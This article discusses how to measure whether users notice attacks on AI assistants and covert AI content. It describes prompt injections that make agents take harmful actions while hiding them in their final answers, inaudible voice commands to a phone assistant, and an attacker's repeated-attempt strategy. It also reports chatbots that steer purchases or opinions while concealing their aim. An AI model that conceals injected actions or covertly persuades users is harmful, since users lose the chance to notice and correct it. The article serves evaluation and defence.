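The share of attacks that succeed unnoticed equals the success rate multiplied by the miss rate (the share of attacks the user doesn't notice) only if success and noticing are independent. They often aren't, because a stronger perturbation tends to make both more likely. In general, with a success rate s and a miss rate u, the share of attacks that succeed unnoticed lies between s + u − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of s and u.

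How soon a user must notice an attack depends on the action the assistant takes. A user who learns that the assistant has sent money only after the transfer may be unable to get it back. Evaluators therefore need to define, for each action, the last moment at which noticing would help, and count any later detection as a miss.

### The most dangerous volume

In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added a synthetic voice to videos and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that processes pictures and sound, multiple-choice questions about them. The voice stated a wrong answer, and the attack succeeded if the model chose that answer. With the voice muted, the model chose it 18.3% of the time through ordinary mistakes, so only the increase above that rate is due to the attack.

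Sixteen people also gave 180 ratings of clips made from 30 videos. For each clip, they said whether they noticed an extra voice and how much of its speech they could make out. The last column below assumes that success and noticing are independent:

| Volume of the added voice | Ratings that missed it | Model chose the attacker's answer | Gain over muted voice | Unnoticed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
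| 0.05 | 77.3% | 21.9% | 3.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 65.2% | 25.1% | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 0.25 | 30.4% | 32.3% | 14.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 2 | 0% | 54.7% | 36.4 points | 0 points |

The attack succeeded most often at volume 2, but everyone noticed it. At 0.05, the stealthiest volume, it seldom changed the model's answer. The unnoticed gain, which reflects both success and stealth, is largest in between, with 0.1 and 0.25 practically tied.

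The independence assumption is doubtful, and these data can't test it because the ratings and the model's answers came from different videos. A loud soundtrack might hide the voice from both people and the model. People would then miss the voice mainly in videos where the attack also failed, and the true figures would be lower than those in the table. Without the assumption, the unnoticed gain at volume 0.25 could be anywhere from 0 to 14 points.

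The percentages also imply only 22 or 23 ratings at each volume. Even if every rating were independent, the 95% intervals for noticing would give an unnoticed gain of 2.0 to 3.2 points at volume 0.05 and 2.2 to 7.1 points at volume 0.25, so either volume could have the larger gain. At volume 2, 23 ratings without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of 14%, which would mean an unnoticed gain of about 5 points. The real uncertainty is greater because each person gave about 11 of the ratings.

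The raters did hear some clips with no added voice, as a control, but the paper's text doesn't give the false-alarm rate for them. At volume 0.05, 22.7% of ratings reported a voice. If raters also reported a voice in 20% of the unchanged clips, their d′ was only about 0.1 and nearly all of those reports were guesses. If they did so in 2%, their d′ was about 1.3. In either case, the raters had been told in the question to listen for an added voice, which an ordinary viewer would have no reason to do.

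Chen and Ghadiyaram describe the attack at volume 0.1 as imperceptible to most people, although listeners reported it in more than a third of ratings. Their most striking results come from volume 2, where the added voice raised attack success against Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, from 9.5% to 43.4%. They don't claim that this version is stealthy, and the recordings differed from those in the listening study. As with the two versions of Qin and colleagues' attack, quoting this success rate beside the 77% miss rate at volume 0.05 would wrongly suggest that a single attack had achieved both.

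### A test on a real phone

An evaluation can measure whether an attack succeeds and whether people notice it on the same trials. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Piggybacking on Perception*, using a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a voice assistant that can operate its apps. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory, aged 20 to 40 and half of them women, asked the phone to check the weather and plan a route while other equipment played a second command. All had passed a hearing test, and they did not know when an attack would come or what it would sound like.

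Each volunteer completed ten trials with each of three kinds of sound, giving 600 judgements in total: commands outside the range of human hearing, audible but distorted commands, and audible speech that a listener might not follow, such as a dialect. The researchers scored awareness, meaning that the volunteer noticed something odd in the sound, separately from comprehension of the command. Someone may hear a voice in an unfamiliar dialect without realising that it is giving the phone orders, and Liu and colleagues report such a gap between awareness and comprehension for the third kind of sound. For the inaudible commands, awareness and comprehension were both low, and the phone carried out the command in about 60% of trials.

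The phone and the volunteer took part in the same trials, so the researchers could have counted how often the phone obeyed while the volunteer noticed nothing, but they report how often each happened separately. They also don't describe any trials without an attack, so we don't know how often the volunteers would have reported odd sounds anyway, particularly outdoors.

The 20 participants made 200 judgements of each kind of sound. If awareness were 10%, the 95% interval would be about ±4 points with independent judgements, and ±7 if two judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.2. The number of people limits the study more than the number of judgements does. Even if none of the 20 had ever noticed anything, as many as 14% of similar people might. The study is reasonable evidence that some attacks on this phone can go unnoticed by attentive adults with good hearing. It doesn't show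 how often the phone's customers would notice, because they include children and older people and probably know less about audio attacks than members of a security laboratory. The researchers call it a focused evaluation rather than a survey of the population.

Users who hear nothing strange can still notice an attack from what the assistant does or fails to do. In the same researchers' computer tests of 11 audio models, the models carried out the user's own request 76% of the time without an attack and 25% of the time during one. In one published example, the model announced that it had switched off the burglar alarm.

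### What the user reads afterwards

Many people who use an agent see little except its final answer. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) therefore divide successful prompt injections into covert ones, where the final answer doesn't reveal that the agent carried out the injected instruction, and overt ones, where it does. The two rates add up to the usual attack success rate.

Attacks with the same success rate can differ enormously on this measure. Against Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, two attacks each succeeded in about 32% of 949 test cases, but one was covert in 2.6% of cases and the other in 23.8%. The measure can also reverse a comparison of defences, as it did for one attack on the open model Qwen3-235B:

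| Defence | Attack success | Covert success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads | 56.9% | 21.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 41.3% | 33.5% |

The first defence does not reduce the attack success rate, while the second does. But the first is clearly better at reducing covert success, because the agent more often revealed what it had done. If the agent can only draft emails, a revealed attack does little harm, so the covert success rate is the more useful measure, but total success matters more if the agent can make irreversible payments.

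GPT-4o labelled each answer by whether it revealed the attack. Lee and colleagues compared these labels with another model's and with people's, and reported good agreement, although people did not check every defence. No users took part. A hurried user might skim past a payment that the answer mentions, or discover a hidden one on the next bank statement. Covert success is therefore a useful measure of whether the answer gave the user a chance to notice the attack, but it does not measure whether users would actually notice it.

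Government institutes have helped to build a similar concealment requirement into a large public test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The paper's co-authors include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and several leading AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer met criteria such as concealing the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 10, with at least 7 needed to pass. None of the eight earlier agent benchmarks that the paper lists required concealment.

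Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the check on the answer, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5%, and only 24% of its harmful actions passed the check on the answer. Models that take the harmful action less often don't always pass this check less often. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a lower overall rate than the older Nova 1 Premier, but its answer passed more often when it took the harmful action (38% compared with 33%).

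These results measure joint outcomes on the same attempts, which improves on separate averages. But Dziemian and colleagues still judged concealment by a model's score, using a pass mark taken from earlier competitions and not tuned on this one. Showing users a few hundred of the passing answers, mixed with answers from attack-free runs, would measure how many people miss the signs of an attack.

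The competition now recurs, and model developers refer to it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 and describes the scenarios by the harm involved, such as leaked private data, destroyed data and unintended payments. A single success rate leaves out information customers need. Developers could easily also report how often the agent took the harmful action at all, and how often it then told the user.

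### Attention, rarity and repetition

Participants in a perception study only have to look or listen, while users of a deployed system have their own work to do. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people who oversaw AI agents, where the problems were hidden defects rather than attacks. Participants ran tests and inspected the output but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied considerably. Asking users whether they would notice an attack, or recording how much they check, is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they notice one.

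A realistic test gives people a task other than looking for attacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a design of this kind to study manipulative websites. Each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. To oversee it, they watched a playback of its actions, which they let continue if they approved and skipped if they disagreed. Researchers could use the same design to compare how often the same person notices an attack when doing a task and when supervising an agent.

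Real attacks are also rare, whereas half the items in a typical study are attacks. Suppose a user catches 60% of attacked recordings and wrongly suspects 5% of ordinary ones, and one recording in 10,000 carries an attack. The user will have more than 800 false alarms for every attack they catch. Most people would stop reacting long before a real attack arrived, and as they became less willing to raise an alarm, they would catch fewer attacks. Reproducing this rarity in a study requires many items. Even with one attack in 200 items, researchers need 20,000 items to observe 100 attacks. They could spread these over many people and several weeks, with participants consenting to occasional harmless test attacks.

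Developers often try to keep users alert by making the agent ask permission. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models what happens when every request tires the person who answers it. In the model, asking about every action is less safe than asking about only some, because a tired reviewer approves almost anything. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. The result comes from simulated reviewers, so the best number of requests for real people is still unknown. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether users disagree with an agent less often over time. Less disagreement could mean that users are tired or that the agent has improved, and the occasional test attacks would help distinguish the two.

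Repetition usually favours the attacker. If each attempt has a chance p of working unnoticed, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 4%, this is 34% after ten attempts and 87% after 50. The formula overstates the danger if the same people are vulnerable every time. If 4% of users always fall for an attack and the others never do, repeating it leaves the figure at 4%. But attackers can vary their methods. In the competition, successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

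The same formula applies to noticing. At volume 0.05 in the video study, 22.7% of ratings reported the voice, so ten independent attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one report. If the first report ends the campaign, the probability that an unnoticed success comes before it is j / (j + w), where j is the chance of an unnoticed success on each attempt and w is the chance of being noticed. This probability is about 11% at volumes 0.05 and 0.1, and only 6% at 0.25. Although volume 0.25 was among the most dangerous for a single attempt, it is only about half as dangerous as the two quieter volumes over a campaign that stops at the first report. These figures are only as reliable as the data behind them, but they explain why a patient attacker may prefer a weaker attack.

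Trained auditors have more practice, more time and better tools than users, so a study of auditors should let them replay, enlarge and measure the items as they would at work. Their weakness is that they may inspect only part of the data. An auditor who inspects a random tenth of a dataset and recognises 90% of the doctored items in it has a 9% chance of catching any particular one. If the attacker needs 50 doctored items, the chance of catching at least one is about 99%, assuming the auditor's judgements are independent. Sampling is therefore a strong defence only against attacks that need many doctored items.

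When an agent works overnight with nobody watching, every attack goes unnoticed until someone looks, so the plain attack success rate is the right measure. A pause for confirmation, which helped in Chen and colleagues' calendar test, protects the user only if the agent waits for the answer. Agents keep records of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Software can detect attacks instead, but it also raises false alarms. The detector that Liu and colleagues built for their audio attacks wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of ordinary requests recorded with street, bus, station or park noise, but 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with meeting noise.

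### Attackers who don't need to hide

In 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* used examples like the pirated boxing match to argue that research on tiny perturbations no longer reflected what attackers want. Part of the argument is that attackers have easier options. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a number plate that only software misreads, because a person may review the photograph. A spray or cover that makes the plate unreadable defeats both the software and the reviewer. The easiest attack is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model makes a mistake. Many defences against small perturbations make this easier, because they raise the model's error rate on ordinary inputs.

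The paper also tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits under the usual limit on pixel changes. Drawing a single line at a random angle across the image left the digit readable but fooled the model after a median of six attempts. Changing only the background reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

Newer systems can be attacked in similar ways. Chen and Ghadiyaram added a spoken sentence to harmful videos, calling them safe and healthy, and the share that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B flagged as harmful fell from 26.2% to 8.0%. If software alone decides whether to publish a video, the uploader has no need to hide the sentence, because viewers who might find it odd hear it only after the video is online.

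Keeping a standard limit lets teams compare defences directly, because they allow the same pixel changes on the same images. They could not do this if each team chose its own idea of a natural-looking attack. A small limit also means that the correct label stays the same. If a change is too small to make a cat look like anything else, "cat" is still the right answer, so researchers can score a million altered images without asking people to label them. The 2018 paper acknowledges that such measurable rules help follow-up research, and that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate. In a footnote, Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, defends the work as basic research that may later prove useful for security.

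The best solutions to the toy problem did not carry over to other kinds of attack. Comparisons between defences were also less reliable than they looked, because finding the worst change within a limit is computationally hard, and a defence can look strong merely because the test attack was weak. Later researchers showed that 18 published defences were less robust than first reported. A shared limit is still the best way to find out which of two defences better resists a given set of changes, provided that both face strong attacks. It provides no evidence about whether users would notice those changes or whether an attacker would stay within the limit.

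Goodfellow suggests connecting such tests with deployment by weighting a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and on attacks by how common attacks are. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by c points and raises it under attack by g points, it raises overall accuracy once the share of attacked inputs exceeds c / (c + g). With a loss of 3 points and a gain of 40, that share is 7%. In the paper's example it was 7.1%, far more than most services are likely to face, although a missed attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake. If a user is watching, g should include only the attacks that the user would have missed.

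### A template for reporting

The last column below describes an imaginary study in which 600 people each play five meeting recordings to an assistant, one of which contains a hidden instruction:

| Item | What to report | Imaginary study |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Who might notice, what they know, what they can compare, and the last moment at which noticing helps | Office workers who did not attend the meeting and can press "stop" until an email goes out |
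| Task | What people were doing, for how long, on what equipment, and the exact question or action that counts as noticing | Taking notes with laptop speakers on; pressing "stop" counts |
| Clean trials | How many items were unaltered, and how many of those raised an alarm | 2,400 clean recordings, 120 alarms (5%) |
| Sensitivity | Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′, with an interval that allows for repeated judgements | 180 of 600 attacks noticed in time (30%), d′ of about 1.1 |
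| Margin | The highest acceptable rate of unnoticed success, fixed in advance, with the reason | 5%, because the company can recall most emails |
| Joint outcome | Four counts from the same trials: worked or failed, noticed in time or not | Worked: 24 unnoticed, 36 noticed; failed: 396 unnoticed, 144 noticed |

For the joint outcome, "worked" has to mean that the model began to follow the instruction, whether or not the person then stopped it. To check this, researchers can let the model continue in a sealed copy of the system.

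In this study the attack worked in 10% of trials and went unnoticed in 70%, so multiplying the rates would give an estimated unnoticed success rate of 7%. The attack actually worked unnoticed in 24 of 600 trials, or 4%. This is below the margin, but the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 5.5%, so the company could not yet conclude that the true rate is acceptable. A stricter margin requires more people. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent trials even if no attack works unnoticed. Researchers who can't measure both outcomes on the same trials can still publish the lowest and highest joint rates that their separate figures allow.

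## Covert content generated by AI

When a language model writes an article from a headline, there is no original to compare it with, so tests of indistinguishability and scores that measure distance from a reference do not apply. By contrast, researchers who test an attack on a meeting recording can play people the untouched recording as a clean trial.

Researchers compare AI work with similar human work, and a false alarm means calling human work AI-made. They need to match the two sets carefully. If all the AI articles were about gardening and all the human ones about tax, readers could learn to sort them by topic.

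People can fail to notice covert AI-generated content in three ways. They may be unable to tell that AI made it. They may not realise that it contains something hidden, such as a watermark, a message or an undisclosed advertisement. Or it may influence them without their noticing. These need separate tests because someone may know that a chatbot wrote a book recommendation without knowing that a publisher paid for it.

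### How well do people recognise AI-made media?

Deepfakes are AI-made media designed to look or sound real. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. The paper reports that detection was not significantly above chance, because the interval includes 50%. This is not evidence that people can't detect deepfakes, since the interval also includes 62%. The result would fail a test of equivalence to chance even with a margin of ±10 percentage points.

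*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, almost the same as in the earlier analysis, but the paper reaches the opposite conclusion, that this is above chance. For unbiased observers, 56.1% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.3. Both analyses also found higher accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection, for instance through training (65.1% in the earlier analysis and 62.2% in the later one).

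These averages combine very different results. *Is this real?* lists studies of deepfake videos in which accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%, so the average for a whole medium is a poor guide to how well people detect any particular fake.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 people. In one study, 300 listeners heard single clips and called each one real or AI-generated. In another, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. They judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. The median listener made the same judgment about two similar-sounding real people 11% of the time.

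A cloned voice can therefore pass as a particular person and still sound artificial to someone listening for that. Listeners also did better with longer clips. The clips averaged about five seconds, while the fake call in President Biden's voice that reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024 lasted 40 seconds. Its length may have made it easier to recognise as fake, but the voters had no warning that it might be.

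For video, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 untrained viewers 18 real clips and 18 AI-made ones. The AI had made some clips from a text description, animated others from a still image, and extended real footage beyond its original frame, which is called outpainting. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates of both studies:

| Items | AI-made items called AI-made | Real items called AI-made | d′ |
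|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.7 |
| Video from text | 43% | 36% | 0.2 |
| Outpainted video | 49% | 36% | 0.3 |
| Video from a still image | 79% | 36% | 1.2 |

Viewers identified fewer than half of the videos made from text as AI-made, but they still gave them that label slightly more often than they gave it to real footage. The study had 87 viewers, but each of the three methods supplied only six clips, which makes their ranking less certain. The methods also seem to have used different generators, which may explain part of the difference between them.

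### The song test that 97% failed

Deezer (2025), a music-streaming company, announced that 97% of people can't tell AI-generated from human-made music. The polling firm Ipsos had played three tracks, two AI-generated and one real, to 9,000 adults in eight countries. O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, explains that listeners failed unless they identified all three tracks correctly.

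Someone who flipped a coin for each track would pass 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of the listeners passed, and the sample is too large for chance to explain the difference.

One possible reason is response bias. Suppose people hear no difference but are reluctant to call a track AI-generated, and do so only 20% of the time. They would pass with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, although 40% of their individual answers would be right. Another possibility is that nearly everyone misjudged one track. If 70% of people got the first track right, 60% the second and 7% the third, about 3% would pass, assuming the answers were independent.

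O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. One got all three right, and 43% of the individual answers were correct. Several people thought one song was so obviously AI-generated that it had to be a trap, so they called it real. They had heard the difference but were counted among those who can't tell. The share of listeners who called each track AI-generated would be much more informative than the pass rate, though three tracks are too few to represent AI music in general.

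### Readers who know the style

The largest differences between observers come from a study of text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) paired American newspaper and magazine articles with AI articles of the same title, subtitle and approximate length. In the first experiment, nine people each judged 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

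Four of the nine participants did not use language models for writing. They called 56.7% of the AI articles AI-generated, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.1). The other five, who often used language models to write or edit, caught 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled only 3.3% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.3). The four non-users were still confident in their answers, rating their confidence 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

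Nine people are too few to estimate how well frequent users do in general. But the researchers noticed the pattern in one frequent user and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. The researchers gave participants no training or feedback. The frequent users relied on words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial", and on formulaic structure. The non-users were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, and expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than people, though it made fewer.

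The five frequent users then judged 240 more articles, including some from other models and some that the AI had reworded to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles they judged overall. Individually, they were less reliable. One of them identified 87% to 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only five of 30 by o1-pro, a model released during the study. When the researchers had o1-pro write in a more human style, this reader identified none. Readers who can recognise one model's writing may therefore miss a newer model's. All these models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

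Later research also suggests that the kind of experience matters. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news text from 1,054 people. On average, participants could not reliably distinguish text by six language models from human writing, but those who reported more expertise in the field were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training helped analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones, and cites earlier findings that experience alone is not enough to recognise the best fakes.

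Detection rates also go out of date, because generators improve and people learn. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) handles this well by presenting its results as a snapshot, with portraits from models available in July 2025 and answers collected from August 2025 onward. Researchers should report both dates and how often participants use the kind of AI being tested.

Outside a laboratory, people can also ask each other whether something is real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where users work this out together, and notes that most experiments test people alone with a fixed set of items. Individual accuracy is the right measure when a fake only has to fool one person on the phone, but when thousands of people can comment on it publicly, one observant viewer may be enough to expose it.

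### Watermarks that only a machine should notice

A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies content as AI-generated. Software has to detect it reliably, but readers should not notice it, because a mark that made the text worse would drive users away and a visible one would be easier to remove.

Software with a secret key can detect a watermark in AI-generated text that looks ordinary to a reader without the key. In a simple scheme, the key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text uses favoured words about 50% of the time. If watermarked text uses them 60% of the time, a 500-word passage has 300 favoured words instead of the expected 250. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 11, so the excess is about 4.5 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. In 50 words, the excess is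 only 1.4 standard deviations, so short passages are hard to identify.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses words by a more elaborate method but relies on the same kind of statistical evidence. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) describes a live test on about 20 million Gemini chatbot answers, some watermarked and some not. The researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and concluded that the watermark did not make the answers worse.

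A test this large can measure satisfaction very precisely. If each group contained 10 million answers, users rated one in 1,000, and 80% of the ratings were positive, the 90% interval for the difference between the groups would be about ±0.9 percentage points. Another advantage is that users were going about their own business.

The ratings are good evidence that the watermark is acceptable but only indirect evidence that it is unnoticeable, because nobody asked these users whether they noticed anything. If the watermark caused an odd word in one answer out of 20 and readers didn't mind, the ratings would be the same. People who rate answers may also differ from the many who never do.

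A stricter test would show people two answers to the same request and ask which one is watermarked. The researchers should first show labelled examples, then use the same key and give feedback throughout, so that participants can learn which words the watermark favours. An equivalence test on participants' later choices would show whether even practised readers still perform close to chance. For pictures and sound, developers can often add the watermark to a finished file, so they can compare the marked version with the unmarked original in an ordinary same/different or ABX test.

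### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

People can read an advertisement without recognising it as one. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people try a chatbot, which worked products into its answers for some of them. The researchers described the study as being about the chatbot's personality. In the groups that saw advertisements, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions". Some participants with more experience of chatbots spotted the advertising at once because other chatbots didn't advertise.

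Some answers had a small "Sponsored" link in the corner, but about half of the people who got them said they hadn't noticed the link. The advertisements also appeared unusually often, in every answer where the product was even remotely relevant, so users might find an occasional one harder to recognise.

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had a GPT-4 shopping assistant steer people towards one of two products. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. When the researchers asked whether the assistant had tried to influence them, 39% had not noticed. The steering worked better on them, but it also had a significant effect on those who did notice. Some of the 61% who noticed might have suspected any shopping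 assistant, and measuring how many would require conversations without steering.

The largest of these experiments is more recent. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book, either with a search engine or with one of five leading chatbots. The researchers had randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored":

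| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot displayed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

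The detection score reflects both whether participants reported bias and how accurately they named the sponsored books, so it can be lower than the share of people who noticed. Participants who reported no bias scored zero, and the others scored the share of the books they named that were sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade without a warning or concealment, 22.3% of participants reported bias and were right about 80.1% of the books they named, which gives a detection score of 17.9%.

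Every group saw sponsored books, so the experiment has no true false-alarm rate. The group that saw neutral descriptions is a rough substitute. The published figures imply that about 10% of this group reported bias, and the books they named were not much more likely to be sponsored than books chosen at random. With 10% as the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.25 for hidden persuasion. The real values may be somewhat higher, because some of that 10% may have noticed that sponsored books came first.

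The labelled group's answers are harder to interpret. Someone who had read the warning and the labels might reasonably answer that the chatbot was not biased, because it had disclosed the sponsorship. The researchers suggest something similar. The results also do not establish that labels are useless. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not significant, but its 90% interval runs from no reduction to a reduction of about 11 points. The two groups also took part weeks apart.

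Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made people less likely to notice the persuasion but also made it less effective. Compared with neutral descriptions, open persuasion raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 points, while hidden persuasion raised it by 13.9 points. If persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book, these increases equal the shares of participants whose choices changed. Only 22.3% reported bias under open persuasion, so at least 12% changed their choice without reporting it. Under hidden persuasion, at most about 14% can have done so. A company that wanted to influence as many people as possible without their noticing might therefore gain little or nothing from concealment.

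Software may miss some covert content. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that detectors can find inserted advertising text, but that the evidence doesn't cover subtler framing. In the book experiment, the tactics most strongly linked to persuasion were raising doubts about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. An auditor might find nothing wrong with one conversation, but comparing many conversations in which different books were sponsored would reveal the pattern.

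### When does influence count as subliminal?

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

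The ban has applied since February 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not roll back anything already in force, and it increased the number of banned practices from eight to ten.

An experiment on a suspected subliminal technique needs at least two parts. Researchers would first randomly assign people to see the same information with or without the technique, and compare their decisions. They would then test awareness on the same materials with a forced choice and an equivalence test, as with altered images.

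The law does not define how hard a person must try to notice, so researchers should also report what participants noticed when they were not warned. They need separate evidence of harm, such as money lost or a worse medical choice.

Chatbot persuasion fits the term "manipulative or deceptive" better than "subliminal", because users consciously read every sentence and only the purpose is hidden. Werner and colleagues say the ban excludes advertising, but the Act's recital protects only common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws. The book experiment probably would not meet the ban's harm requirement. The books cost $7.40 on average, and people who had used a persuasive chatbot turned down a dollar to keep their book about as often as the others did. The same tactics could do much more harm if the product were a loan.

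### When is it obvious that a chatbot is AI?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* explains that the amendment delayed only parts of a separate duty to mark AI output so that machines can detect it. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and the rules on making watermark detectors work together apply from 2 February 2027.

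Under the EU's AI Act, providers don't have to tell people about the AI if it is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) read this exception narrowly, according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm. They also reject some kinds of notice, such as a vague reference to an "assistant" or a watermark that users can't see. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

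*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) came close to testing obviousness. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Afterwards, 98% to 99% said they had talked to an AI, even in the group that saw no label. But nobody talked to a human, so participants who would say "AI" about any online chat were also counted as right. Participants' memory was also unreliable, since 29.5% of the group without a label remembered seeing one.

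A better test of the exception would randomly connect some people to a human and others to the AI. The Act requires people to be informed by the first interaction at the latest, so researchers should stop some conversations after the first exchange and ask participants whether they think they are talking to a human or an AI. The participants should resemble the service's real users. Covington reports that the draft guidelines used the "average consumer" of EU consumer law as the benchmark. The experiment can estimate how many such people realise that they are talking to AI, but a court would have to decide how many are enough for the exception to apply.

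Knowing that a chatbot is AI may not protect people from its influence. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The 90% interval for the label's effect, −2.0 to +2.1 points, fell within the ±3.7-point margin the researchers had set in advance, which is good evidence that the label made little difference. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their opinions shifted by only 6.3 points, though the experiment can't separate the effects of these details.

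The Act separately requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose them. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* notes that the standard for deepfakes in the draft guidelines was based on the actual audience, which may be diverse, rather than on its average member. A test could use the design of *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*. One group watches five authentic videos, another watches four of them and a deepfake, and everyone says whether anything seemed out of the ordinary. Researchers would need to publish the results separately for different kinds of viewer.
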